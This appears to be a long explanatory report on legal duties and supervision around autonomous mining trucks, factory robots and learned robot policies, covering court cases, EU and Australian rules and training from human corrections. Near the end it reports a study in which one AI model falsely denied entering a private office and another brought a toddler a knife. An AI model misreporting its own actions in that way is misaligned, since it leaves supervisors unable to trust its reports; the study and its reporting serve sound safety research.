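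The theories therefore disagree mainly about how much of the blame belongs to the people in the control room. The trainee seems to deserve very little for looking at the wrong dozer, because anyone who supervises three machines has to look away from two of them. The conversation after lunch is a better reason for blame. The trainee and the instructor had time to think and should have known where the dozers were working, but they didn't tell the excavator operator, and he didn't ask.

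The managers had far more time than that. They let a person's safety depend on a conversation and a bank of loose rock, although they knew of a more reliable protection. The regulator advised other mines to ask "why not?" instead of "why?" when deciding whether to add a protection.

The mine's new equipment stops a dozer that gets too close to the excavator, but allows a 30-second override so that someone can move the dozer away. An operator who used the override without checking where the excavator was would deserve much more blame than the trainee, because the system would already have given a clear warning.

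## How law and safety standards assign duties

Safety law usually gives each role its own duty, rather than placing a single duty on whoever was in control of the machine. The manufacturer, the mine operator and a manager can therefore all be in breach over one accident. An accident can also happen without anyone being in breach, as the Wilpinjong collision showed.

Every Australian state except Victoria has adopted a version of the same model law on work health and safety. Under this law, several people can have the same duty, and nobody can transfer a duty to someone else. Each person has to meet the duty to the extent that they can influence and control the matter. A mining company therefore can't excuse a failure on the grounds that the manufacturer of its trucks had a similar duty. Giving up control in a contract doesn't reduce the company's duty either, because the duty depends on the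 control the company would have had without the contract.

Control still affects how much each party has to do. But it is an offence to breach a duty in a way that exposes someone to a risk of death or serious injury, so a prosecutor doesn't have to prove that there was a collision, or whether the operator or the control system was in command during one. An incident like the one in which two trucks drove off as operators were about to board them could therefore lead to a conviction, even though nobody was hurt.

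Most of these duties require only what is "reasonably practicable". This depends on how likely and how serious the harm is, what people know or should know about it, and what protections are available. Cost is considered last, and a company can leave out a protection because of cost only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Wilpinjong made a judgement about what was reasonably practicable when it decided not to fit collision avoidance to manned machines.

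### Designers and manufacturers

The Australian model law requires anyone who designs, makes, imports or supplies a machine to make it as safe as is reasonably practicable for the people who operate and maintain it. They must also test it and pass on what they know about its hazards.

European rules for manufacturers are more detailed. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive. The changeover is on 20 January 2027, according to CECheck's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, and machines already on the market by then don't have to meet the new rules. A company that builds a machine for its own use counts as a manufacturer, so a car maker that assembles its own robot cell has a manufacturer's duties as well as an employer's.

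The manufacturer has to design the control system so that reasonably foreseeable human errors don't create a hazard. Restoring a lost network connection must not make the machine start unexpectedly. This rule is relevant to the Christmas Creek collision, in which a truck reversed into another truck after its Wi-Fi came back. The manufacturer should also avoid giving operators "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". Bainbridge warned in 1983 that people do this kind of monitoring badly.

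Manufacturers often rely on standards such as ISO 10218, which covers industrial robots, but a standard is not law by itself. EU law presumes that a machine following a "harmonised" standard meets the legal requirements that standard covers. The presumption applies only once the European Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal, so ISO's publication of the 2025 edition was not enough. In the United States, the federal workplace regulator, OSHA, has no regulation specifically for robots and relies on general rules about guarding machines and cutting off their power before maintenance. A court may still treat ISO 10218 as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

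### Robert Williams and the storage system

The first well-known lawsuit over a death caused by a robot shows how separate the duties of manufacturer and employer can be. According to the Michigan Court of Appeals in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc.* (1987), Robert Williams went into the third level of an automated storage area at Ford on 26 January 1979 to investigate a malfunction, and a transfer vehicle struck him from behind and crushed him. In the popular version, he was fetching a part.

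His widow, Sandra Williams, sued Litton, whose Unit Handling Systems division had designed and built the system. She argued that the system was not reasonably safe and that Litton had failed to warn her husband of foreseeable dangers. According to the Computer History Museum, the family said the robot made no warning noise. The jury found Litton liable for negligence and breach of an implied warranty, and awarded $10 million. Litton then settled for a smaller sum without admitting fault.

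Litton tried to recover this money from Ford. It claimed that Ford had promised to train its employees on the system and to keep them out of the storage area unless the lockout system was on, but had done neither for Williams. The appeals court rejected the claim, and the Michigan Supreme Court upheld that decision in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (December 1989).

One reason Ford did not have to reimburse Litton was workers' compensation, which gives injured workers or their families benefits without requiring them to prove fault, but generally bars them from suing the employer. Making Ford reimburse Litton would have indirectly imposed the liability that this system generally prevents. Ford could have agreed to reimburse Litton in an express contract, but its promise to train people did not amount to an agreement to pay if one of them died.

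The other reason was that the family had accused Litton of being negligent itself, not of being responsible for Ford's negligence. The Michigan Court of Appeals said that a manufacturer has a duty not to put defective products on the market, while an employer has a duty to supervise and instruct people who work with dangerous machines. Even if Ford had broken its promises, Litton would have been liable for its own failure.

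The family therefore got compensation without anyone having to decide how much of the accident was Ford's fault. But Litton may have paid for some of Ford's mistakes too. Since a reform in 1995, Michigan juries have generally divided damages according to each party's share of the fault. That is fairer to a manufacturer, but it brings back the difficult question of how much each party contributed.

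### Integrators and Wanda Holbrook

A robot arm can't do much until a company called the integrator gives it a tool, a program and a place among other machines. The integrator's choices can matter more than the robot maker's, as they did in the death of Wanda Holbrook, a maintenance technician at the Ventra Ionia plant in Michigan. The following account comes from *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan, 2021).

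The plant made trailer hitches for Ford pickup trucks. Prodomax, a Canadian integrator, had turned a set of robots into an assembly line with six zones, separated by walls that partly lowered to let parts through. To enter a zone, a worker pressed a button outside its door and waited for a green light. The robots in that zone then stopped and its walls rose, while the other zones kept running.

On 7 July 2015, a robot in zone 150 reached over the lowered wall into zone 140 to pick up a welded hitch. The hitch was misaligned, and the robot got stuck across the wall, which kept the wall from rising. Holbrook entered zone 150 through its door and apparently saw the problem. She should have left and entered zone 140 through its own door. Instead she took the robot's control box and climbed over the wall, so zone 140 still had power and robots from zone 130 could still reach into it.

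Nobody knows exactly what happened next, but Holbrook seems to have moved the stuck robot out of the way. Sensors in zone 140 checked whether there was room for a new hitch, and if the old one shifted four millimetres, they could register the place as empty. They apparently did, and a robot from zone 130 brought in another hitch and crushed her head. Within hours, someone reprogrammed the line so that opening any door stopped all the zones involved. Holbrook had opened the door of zone 150, so the new program would probably have saved her.

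Safety investigators fined her employer $7,000, according to Food Manufacturing. Her husband, William Holbrook, sued several companies connected with the line. The $75,000 figure Food Manufacturing gives for the suit is only the threshold for bringing this kind of case in federal court. The claims against most of the companies soon ended. Law360's *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* reports that one robot maker left the case in 2019 because none of its machines were involved. FANUC, which made the line's robots, left by agreement in June 2021.

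That September, Judge Hala Jarbou dismissed the claims against Flex-N-Gate, which had ordered the line and was an affiliate of Holbrook's employer. Both sides agreed that the company was neither a manufacturer nor a seller. The claims against Prodomax continued.

Prodomax had argued that it wasn't liable because Holbrook had misused the line. Her husband accepted that she had, but Michigan law protects a manufacturer only from misuse it couldn't reasonably foresee. Prodomax's engineering manager had explained that the walls, even when lowered, were meant to stop people crossing between zones. Someone standing on the platform beside the wall also had only 37 inches (94 centimetres) to climb. Jarbou concluded that Prodomax had foreseen what Holbrook did. She did not decide whether the line was defective, and acknowledged that it might have been as safe as anyone could reasonably expect. No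 verdict against Prodomax appears to be public.

### Is a control program a product?

The two sides in Holbrook's case also disagreed about whether the software that controlled when the robots moved and which zones shut down was a product. Michigan caps damages in product cases, and William Holbrook wanted to bring an ordinary negligence claim as well, so he argued that it was not. The companies argued that it was, and Jarbou agreed because the line could not have moved without the program, which made the program at least a component of the line. The cap therefore applied unless a jury found gross negligence.

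*Software Liability* (2022), by the law firm Faegre Drinker, notes that American courts have largely found that software is not a product, so this ruling, which treated it as one, may be an outlier. The ruling's reasoning seems right for a program that runs one assembly line, since it would be odd to count a badly placed wall as a design defect but not a badly chosen shutdown rule.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product whether it comes inside a machine or separately. Free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is exempt. For products that go on the market after that date, an injured person has to prove a defect, the harm and the link between them, but not negligence. A manufacturer is also liable for defects caused by updates under its control. Treating software as a product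 makes a claim easier under the directive, although in Michigan it limited what the family could recover.

Under the directive, a manufacturer's liability to the victim stays the same even if a third party, such as a careless employer, contributed to the harm. A court can reduce it if the victim was partly at fault, so in a case like Holbrook's, a European court might award less compensation because she climbed over the wall.

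A factory that changes its equipment can legally become a manufacturer without meaning to. HMS Networks, which sells industrial communication equipment, warns that a company that adds a machine and creates new or greater hazards becomes the manufacturer of the whole system. The Machinery Regulation's test for a modified machine is narrower. It is met only if the original manufacturer did not plan the change and the new hazard or greater risk calls for certain kinds of additional protection, such as guards that require changes to the safety control system. Adding a faster robot might meet this test if the old fence no longer gave enough protection.

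### Employers and mine operators

The employer or mine operator usually has the widest duty, because it chooses the machines, layout, staff and procedures. The code of practice *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (Department of Mines and Petroleum, 2015) explains how this duty fits with the supplier's. It divides those involved into "system builders", who design, supply or install an autonomous system, and "system operators", who use it.

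The builder should tell the operator which risks remain after the design is finished and how the system performs, such as how quickly it responds. The operator should include this information in the mine's safety plan, train everyone on site, manage changes and investigate incidents. It should also check any equipment it supplies itself, such as the radio network, against the builder's requirements. Each depends on the other to do its part well. A mine can't set a safe distance from a truck if the builder hasn't disclosed how long the truck takes to stop, and the builder has no way of knowing that a mine has opened a new road without signs, as happened at Jimblebar.

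Most of this is advice, which the code marks with "should", keeping "must" for legal requirements. But courts can use the code as evidence of what people know about a hazard and what is reasonably practicable. A mine may use another method if it is at least as safe, such as, perhaps, following ISO 17757, the standard for autonomous earth-moving machines. The group that wrote the code met the ISO committee in 2014, while the standard was being prepared, to keep the two consistent.

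The code does not cover remote operations centres, driverless trains or underground coal mines. Omitting the operations centres now looks like a serious gap, because many of the decisions that affect the trucks come from control rooms, although the general duties still apply there. The code also predates the state's current safety laws, but ABLIS, a government information service for businesses, still lists it as a way to comply with them. Regulations from 2022 also require a mine operator to set up a safety management system, according to Mining Magazine's *WA launches code of practice for mine safety* (2022).

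The New South Wales parliament has passed a law requiring businesses to ensure that allocating work through algorithms, AI or other automation doesn't put health and safety at risk, according to the legal news service Mondaq. Excessive workloads are one of the risks they must consider. A mine might breach this duty if its software keeps sending loaders to a control-room operator who is already behind, even if no loader hits anything.

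In the United States, the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) does not appear to have separate rules for driverless trucks. It relies mainly on general rules and on a few that cover particular equipment. A 2015 rule requires most continuous mining machines in underground coal mines to have systems that stop the machine when someone gets too close. Another rule, in force since 2024, requires mines to have a written safety programme for surface mobile equipment, which includes identifying new technology and considering whether to adopt it. Federal law makes the mine operator liable for civil penalties without proof of fault, so MSHA can penalise a company for a violation without establishing whether a person or a control system caused it.

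### What company officers have to know

Directors and senior executives, whom the law calls officers, can also be personally liable. In American mines, they are generally liable only if they knowingly authorised, ordered or carried out a violation. Under the Australian model, they must exercise "due diligence" by taking reasonable steps to ensure that the company meets its own duties. New Zealand adopted a similar duty after the Pike River coal mine disaster, and a death at the Port of Auckland became an important test of it. The cranes there had human operators, but the accident involved an exclusion zone much like those around autonomous machines.

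The High Court of New Zealand's *Gibson v Maritime New Zealand* (2026) describes the death of Pala'amo Kalati, a lasher, whose job was to fasten shipping containers to each other and to the deck. The port prohibited anyone from coming within three container widths, about 7.3 metres, of a working crane. In the early hours of 30 August 2020, the foreman allowed Kalati and another lasher to work right next to a bay where a crane was lifting containers. The foreman knew both the rule and where the crane was. The crane operator didn't know the lashers were there and couldn't see them on his cameras. When he lifted two containers, a third that was still locked to them at one corner came up too, broke loose and killed Kalati.

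The port company pleaded guilty. It admitted, among other failures, that it had not clearly documented the exclusion zones or properly checked that workers kept to them. The three-container rule appeared in the training assessment forms but not in the training manuals.

The regulator also prosecuted the chief executive, Tony Gibson. A court found him guilty in 2024 of failing to take reasonable steps to ensure and verify that there was a clear and effective exclusion zone. It fined him NZ$130,000 and ordered him to pay NZ$60,000 in costs. The court acquitted him over a staffing change during the pandemic. In March 2026 the High Court dismissed his appeal.

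Gibson's lawyers argued that the court had made him a proxy for the company's failures. The port had about 650 employees and a health and safety team of ten, and he worked 12 to 14 hours a day on many other matters. They also complained that the regulator had singled him out by not charging the board members or other senior managers, according to Simpson Grierson's *High Court upholds Gibson conviction*. That complaint may be a fair criticism of the regulator, but it doesn't show that Gibson met his own duty.

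According to Lane Neave's *Appeal dismissed*, the failure most directly linked to the death was that the officer hadn't made sure the company properly monitored night-shift work and had further technical controls for overhead loads. The courts did not expect him to stand on the wharf at night himself. Mondaq summarises the lesson as the difference between "work as planned" and "work as done". An officer needs a system that measures whether people follow the rules, and can't just accept assurances that they do.

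The decision doesn't bind Australian courts, but they may find it persuasive because the two countries' laws are very similar. It gives managers of an automated mine reason to check how often people enter exclusion zones without permission, override protective stops or work with broken tracking devices. They would have less excuse than Gibson for not knowing, because the control system may already record much of this.

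New Zealand may narrow officers' duty. According to Mondaq, a bill before its parliament in 2026 would replace the open-ended duty with a complete list of the steps an officer must take. The list would make it clearer what officers must do, but they might be tempted to stop checking once they had completed every step.

### Supervisors and workers

Under the Australian model, workers must take reasonable care of their own safety, avoid endangering others, and follow reasonable instructions as far as they can. These duties are much lighter than the company's, and breaking them doesn't cancel anyone else's. Holbrook broke a mandatory procedure, but the claims against the integrator still went ahead.

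The law specifies little about the duties of someone who supervises several machines, so what it requires companies to provide for that person matters more. The Machinery Regulation defines a supervisor as the person responsible for supervising autonomous mobile machinery. The manufacturer must give the supervisor a complete and accurate remote view of the machine's activity and location, with alerts about present or imminent danger. The machine must not be able to run when this supervisory function is off.

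This function allows the supervisor only to stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position and state. These actions are available only when the supervisor can see the working area, directly or through cameras, and the protective devices are working. Read strictly, the rule does not allow the supervisor to use this function to send a truck to a new destination, so manufacturers would presumably have to provide a separate control for that.

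The machine must also perform its safety functions by itself, even while following the supervisor's orders. It must work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around the edge, or be able to detect people and obstacles, or both if the risk assessment shows a need. The Wilpinjong dozers worked inside virtual fences and could not detect the excavator. The presence of a manned excavator inside the fences would be a strong reason to require both protections, although a manufacturer might have thought the fences sufficient.

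The EU's AI Act imposes a more general duty of human oversight. Providers of "high-risk" AI systems must design them so that people can understand the systems' limits, notice when they are relying on the systems too much, and override or stop them. Companies that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These rules were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products.

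The amendment removed most of the AI Act's direct high-risk duties for machinery. Under the original Act, a manufacturer might have had to satisfy both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation for the same machine, as the law firm Cooley explains. Eurogip, a French organisation concerned with workplace risks, expects that manufacturers won't need a separate assessment under the AI Act. The European Commission must instead write the high-risk design requirements, including human oversight, into the Machinery Regulation. These additions should apply by 2 August 2028, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*.

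The Commission does not have to carry over the duty to assign oversight to competent people. A factory's duty to train its supervisors and give them enough time will therefore still come mainly from ordinary workplace safety law. The manufacturer may have to supply a good stop button and a clear display, but the employer decides how many machines each person has to watch.

The amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which helps determine whether an AI system is high-risk. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that the system's intended purpose must be to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software that only improves performance or convenience doesn't count. A camera system that stops a robot when it detects a person would qualify. Software that only chooses the fastest route for a truck probably would not, even though a bad route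 can contribute to a collision.

### Records an investigator needs

Separate duties make it easier to hold someone liable, but an investigator still has to find out whether each party met its own. With a semi-autonomous machine, much of the evidence is in software. The Machinery Regulation requires some of the most useful records, but leaves others out or treats them unclearly:

| Record | What it could help to settle | Requirement in the Machinery Regulation |
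|---|---|---|
| Mode, and what caused each change | Whether the trucks that drove off in 2019 had ever been suspended | None by name |
| Commands, with the time and who or what gave them | Whether someone told the Christmas Creek truck to continue | Unclear: a log of any "intervention", which may mean only changes to software |
| Version of the safety software | Which shutdown rule was running when Holbrook died | Yes, for five years after each upload |
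| Data behind automatic safety decisions | Why a machine treated an occupied space as empty | For one year, if the machine's behaviour is designed to evolve |
| What the operator's screen showed | Whether the Wilpinjong trainee could have seen the danger | None by name |

The machine must also be able to identify its safety software at any time and keep evidence of changes to the software or its settings. The five-year and one-year records, however, exist only to show a national authority, on a reasoned request, that the machine meets the regulation. An injured worker would have to obtain relevant evidence another way, such as through the new Product Liability Directive, which lets courts order a company to disclose it. If the company refuses, the court can presume that the product was defective.

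The AI Act's rules also require high-risk systems to log events automatically, and the provider must keep those logs for at least six months if it controls them. The Commission has to bring these requirements into the Machinery Regulation. Six months may be too short, because an investigator may want to compare an accident with similar near misses from a year earlier.

In Australia, the model law requires a business to report deaths, serious injuries and certain dangerous incidents immediately, and to keep a record of each report for at least five years. Whoever manages the workplace must also leave the site undisturbed, as far as is reasonably practicable, until an inspector arrives or releases it. The site includes any machinery involved, and it would make sense to treat the machine's program and maps the same way. The Holbrook line had a new program within hours of her death. Such a change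 may be necessary to protect other workers, but someone should first save a copy of the old program, settings and logs.

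## Machines whose behaviour is learned

An investigator with a copy of a robot's program can usually find the instruction that made the robot move. After Wanda Holbrook's death, someone could rewrite the line's shutdown rule within hours because the rule was explicit. Some newer robots instead get their movements from a trained model, a huge set of numbers that a computer has adjusted until camera images and an instruction, such as "put the bracket in the tray", produce suitable movements. An investigator can save the model and run it again, but reading its numbers doesn't explain a movement the way reading a line of a program does.

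Roboticists call such a model a policy. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models, which turn images and text into commands for the robot's motors.

A driverless haul truck's behaviour is much easier to describe than that of a machine controlled by a large learned policy. The truck may use learned software to recognise obstacles, but it keeps to mapped roads, and people can write down what it should do in each mode. Hajnorouzi and colleagues note that mathematical methods for proving a system safe have worked well where engineers can model its control logic precisely. A large learned policy is much harder to model this way, so developers mostly have to test it repeatedly and count the failures.

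A robot's success rate on one task may be a poor guide to its success rate on the next. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports Google DeepMind's own figures for a model from July 2026. A humanoid robot succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. In another test, it picked things up from a shelf 76% of the time and from the floor 46%. A supervisor who had watched only the easier version of either task would expect too much of the robot on the harder one.

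Retraining a robot to improve at one task may make it worse at another, because retraining adjusts numbers that the model uses for everything. By contrast, when a programmer changes a truck's speed limit on one ramp, the limits on the other ramps stay the same. Two otherwise identical robots working side by side may also behave differently if only one has the latest version of the model.

### Turning corrections into training data

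Training often starts with a person teleoperating the robot through a task while software records the camera images and the movements. A computer then adjusts a model until it produces similar movements from similar images. This resembles the record-playback machine tools of the 1940s, except that the robot can adapt if a part lies at a new angle.

Skilled people rarely make mistakes when demonstrating a task, so a robot that learns by copying them sees few examples of how to recover from one. If the robot grips a phone slightly off-centre, it may end up in a position that none of the recordings cover and make a bigger mistake. In a method called DAgger, an expert supplies the right action for situations that the robot has got into. In a later version, HG-DAgger, the expert watches the robot and decides when to take over, as *UniIntervene++* (2026) explains.

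*ALOE* (2026) sets out a full training procedure of this kind:

1. A person teleoperates the robot through several demonstrations, and the developers train the model to imitate them.
2. The robot attempts the task by itself while a person watches.
3. If the robot is about to do something unsafe, such as drop a phone, the person takes over and the attempt ends early.
4. If the robot fails or runs out of time, the person puts everything back as it was at the point of failure and shows how to finish from there.
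5. Software stores the robot's attempts and the person's corrections until there are enough successes (50 for the phone task).
6. The developers retrain the model. One part learns to estimate how good each action is, and another learns to choose actions with high estimates.
7. The robot returns to step 2 with the updated model.

The person has to intervene often in the early rounds and less often later. This is traded control, but each turn the person takes can change what the machine does on its next turn. At Northparkes, by contrast, a loader doesn't learn to fill its bucket from an operator filling it manually.

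Operators can also correct the model through simultaneous control. *Hand-in-the-Loop* (2026) lets the operator take over fully or use a "copilot" mode, in which the model mostly controls the robot and the operator adds small adjustments. The robot blends the two commands, and the model later trains on the result.

If the operator's hand and the robot's are in different positions when the operator takes over from the model, the robot's hand can jump, according to research that *ROVE* (2026) cites. *AutoIntervene* (2026) uses a pair of linked arms, similar to Goertz's manipulator. While the model is in control, both arms receive its commands and stay aligned, so the operator starts from the right position. The software also starts the handover itself, based on scores for the camera view and the planned movement, and takes control back when the scores are good enough.

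### Corrections that are wrong

These methods work best when the person knows better than the robot. *Q-OIL* (2026) tested this with eight people familiar with teleoperation, who supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. They tended to step in when the robot's progress stalled, but their action was better than the robot's in only about 52 to 70% of corrections.

At the lower end, that is hardly better than a coin toss. People may have correctly judged that the robot was stuck but moved it clumsily. Some training methods allow for this. One treats the moment of takeover as a sign that the robot was doing badly, but does not assume that the person's next actions were a good example to copy.

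Treating a lack of intervention as approval is also risky. The Sirius method uses takeovers as evidence of how much the person trusts the robot. But someone who supervises several robots may miss one robot's mistake because they are looking at another, as the trainee at Wilpinjong was. The mistake could then enter the training data as acceptable behaviour.

Remote operators gain a new kind of influence when their corrections are used to train the model. A loader operator's bad turn affects one trip, but a bad correction could affect every robot that receives the next version of the model. By then, the operator may have finished their shift, and it would be hard to tell which of thousands of corrections had caused the problem.

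### Learning across a fleet

*Learning While Deploying* (2026) trained a single model on 16 two-armed robots, using people's corrections and the robots' own attempts. The robots did eight tasks, including restocking groceries and jobs that took three to five minutes. The model reached an average success rate of 95% and improved most on the longest jobs.

A larger fleet needs more people if each robot needs someone to correct it. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) tried to avoid this in a fleet of up to 96 robots. People supplied demonstrations and corrections at the start, then only marked each attempt as a success or failure and reset the equipment.

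When a robot failed, software took up to three seconds of images and joint positions from just before the failure. It searched the whole fleet's successful attempts for similar moments and gave the actions around those moments more weight in training. A robot that had fumbled a phone could therefore learn from another robot that had packed one from nearly the same position.

On the phone-packing task, successes rose from 95 to 118 of 120 test attempts (79.2% to 98.3%). The tests used two robots that had not contributed to the training data, so the model had not just learned the quirks of particular arms. Final success rates on the five tasks ranged from 93.3% to 99.2%.

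These are impressive results for robots handling real objects, but 120 attempts are too few to establish the reliability that a factory needs from a safety function. With two failures in 120, the true failure rate could plausibly be between about 0.2% and 6%. The tests also measured only whether the phone was packed, not whether the arm would ever hit someone.

### Humanoids on the production line

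*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a vision-language-action model from Google DeepMind on 10 November. The Chinese news report *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026) describes the model's trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apollo 2, a humanoid made by the American company Apptronik, picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. One model kept track of the whole job while another controlled the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96% of the time.

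DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts, so the 96% could mean 24 successes out of 25 or 960 out of 1,000. It also did not disclose how long the attempts took or the pace of the line. Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, said closing the remaining gap would be difficult, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*. Parada said developers had to choose between the highest accuracy on particular jobs and the ability to do many jobs.

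If a robot handles 100 brackets an hour, fails on four of them, and each failure takes two minutes to sort out, it needs eight minutes of someone's time every hour. One person could look after about seven such robots, with hardly a break. This assumes the robots report every failure, but a bracket in the wrong slot may go unnoticed until a worker tries to fit it to a car.

People have also taught factory humanoids by remote control. Mercedes-Benz said in 2025 that experienced production workers had trained earlier Apollo robots this way in Berlin. A humanoid is harder to control remotely than a loader because it may have dozens of joints, while a loader needs little more than steering, speed and bucket commands. *ROVE* therefore treats remote operators' corrections to humanoids as a mixture of good and bad examples.

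Remote operators can make a humanoid robot look more capable than it is. A count of finished parts doesn't show whether the model controlled the robot throughout or a person took over every few minutes. Buyers would learn more from the number of takeovers per hour and how long each one lasted.

### Language models as robot drivers

General-purpose language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can now control robots by writing and running code. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested nine of them with a simulated humanoid that had 29 joints and a camera in its head. Each model practised a task five times, kept its notes and code, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes. There were ten tasks, so each model had 100 scored attempts.

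The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61. It was perfect at fitting a part onto a cart brought by a conveyor. All nine models walked the robot to its goal every time without disturbing the packages in the way. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

A separate controller helped the models with walking by keeping the robot balanced. Laurente-Ticong also reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that every robot that moved a box onto a shelf squeezed it between its palms rather than closing its fingers around it. In an extra test, seven of the nine models broke a dish at least once, even though they had been told it was fragile.

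Longer jobs are harder still. Báo Mới's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* describes another November test, in which nine models tried 16 complete workflows from places such as warehouses and laboratories. None completed a workflow with a simulated robot body, although the best managed 46 of 80 separate steps when each began from a prepared starting position. Fakti.bg's *Technology giant NVIDIA and Bulgarian INSAIT have created a new platform* reports that in a test by the chipmaker NVIDIA and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, the best models succeeded about a third of the time on sequences of eight to ten actions. Small error rates compound over such sequences, so a robot that gets each action right 90% of the time, with independent errors, will get ten in a row right only 35% of the time.

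These figures may soon be out of date. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five sets of robot tasks and found that the share of tasks the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% in three months. Nine of the ten highest-ranked systems were less than three months old. Playground sells evaluations of robot models, so it benefits from interest in the subject. Change this fast would also be a problem for supervisors, because what they had learned about a robot's weaknesses might no longer apply a few months later.

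The same model can perform differently when the software around it changes. In an experiment that Laurente-Ticong describes, robot arms driven by Astra had to stand three bottles upright. Better control software raised successes from five in ten to ten in ten and cut the typical time from 16.6 minutes to four. Testing only the model could miss a change like this.

### Loading rock

Learned control is appealing for digging in mines because nobody has managed to write adequate rules for the task. Manufacturers already offered automatic bucket filling, but Ruiz-del-Solar wrote in early 2025 that no commercial system could do the job in block-caving mines such as Northparkes. Damp rock that sticks together adds to the usual difficulties of digging.

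Learning might cope with much of this variety, but Ruiz-del-Solar warns that learning algorithms fail in rare situations because they have no examples to train on. He proposes that the loader work by itself and ask a person for help when it needs to. The person could also take full control if they noticed something unsafe. A loader that recorded this help could train on it, much as the phone-packing robots did, though awkward boulders may be too rare to provide many examples.

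Commercial obstacles also make it hard for researchers to put their own software on a mining machine. There are no common standards for connecting it, and contracts often forbid anyone to interfere with the equipment. These contracts slow research, but they also keep untested changes off heavy vehicles.

### Industrial practices that carry over

Exclusion zones keep people and machines apart regardless of how the machine chooses its movements, so they suit robots with learned behaviour as well as programmed ones. A closed area also limits what the robot will encounter. If the bins and brackets inside it always look much the same, the robot is less likely to face something unlike its training data.

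Machines lose working time when they stop to let workers in. In a simulation of an underground mine cited by Ruiz-del-Solar, moving the boundaries as people moved cut this loss from 24% of working time to between 5 and 7%. The saving depends on the control system tracking everyone's location, and at Wilpinjong the excavator's tracking device was broken.

Independent stops transfer especially well to machines whose behaviour is learned. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says an earlier version of its model was designed to stop work when people came close, but that this was "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A light curtain would still stop the robot if the model failed to recognise a person. Google DeepMind (2026) says its later models have also combined physical safety measures with AI safeguards.

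Humanoid robots are harder to stop safely, because one that loses power may fall on the person the stop was meant to protect. A protective stop might have to halt the model's commands while a separate controller keeps the robot upright. The legs could then keep moving after the arms had stopped, so people nearby would need to know which movements to expect.

Showing the mode is still useful on a robot with learned behaviour, but it tells people less than it does on a haul truck. A blue light on a truck means that the truck is following its assigned road. On the robot, the same light would mean that the model is in control, which gives little indication of what the robot will do next. Supervisors would also need to know which version of the model is running and which tasks it has been tested on. The robot should not switch to a new version while a person is working beside it.

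Mines limit how many machines each person supervises, and robots whose behaviour is learned need a limit too. The limit depends on how often the robots need help, which can change with each update. A factory could start each new version with fewer robots per person and add more as it collects data. It would also need to check for failures that the robots don't report, since a robot that never requests help may be bad at detecting its mistakes.

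Naming who is responsible for a machine matters more when more parties can influence it. Google DeepMind tells people who want to test its models that they are responsible for using them safely. This doesn't remove any legal duties the supplier has, and a factory may know very little about how the supplier trained the model. But if the factory's operators supply the corrections, the factory has also helped to shape the robot's behaviour. Someone should therefore have the job and the authority to approve or reject each update, and should have access to the test results.

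### Where these practices are weaker

Most of these industrial practices assume that machines and people will make mistakes, and they limit the harm without requiring anyone to predict each mistake. This makes them useful for machines whose behaviour is hard to predict. They work less well when a machine has to operate among the people it could harm. Mine operators can close a tunnel, but a robot that helps people at home can't keep away from them. It can move slowly and limit its force, as cobots do, but this offers little protection if it is carrying a pan of hot oil.

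An open setting also makes it harder to plan for the machine's weaknesses. Mine operators know their trucks have trouble on wet roads and can compensate for it, but nobody has a complete list of what a robot will fail to detect in someone's kitchen.

Fast movements leave a person less time to correct them. Many policies plan a short series of movements at a time, and *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) points out that a robot may carry out part of a bad series before the operator notices. An arm moving at half a metre per second covers 35 centimetres in the 0.7 seconds that a person might take to react. One remedy is to show the operator the planned movement in advance. The water cart driver at Jimblebar had a similar display of the truck's path, but it didn't prevent the collision. Where a mistake could hurt someone within a second, an automatic stop or a lower speed is more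 dependable than a supervisor.

Supervision is hardest when the supervisor can't tell whether the machine has done its job properly. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models from the AI company Anthropic in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when the situations were only described in text, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations. One model, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations.

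In 62 of 100 simulations of another scenario, Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office, although it knew or suspected that it had. The experiments were designed to bring out failures, so these aren't the rates to expect in ordinary use, but they show that a supervisor shouldn't rely on the machine's own report. A sensor on the office door would have shown whether the machine had gone in, just as a mine's position records show where a truck has been.

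Some work can't be checked by something as simple as a door sensor. If a model writes a long control program for a chemical plant, a supervisor may be unable to find a subtle mistake in it, or may need as long to check the program as to write it. Bainbridge described the same difficulty in 1983 with computers that made better decisions than the people checking them. The supervisor may do better to restrict what the model can do, for example by letting it change a copy of the program and run it in a simulator, but not install it in the plant.
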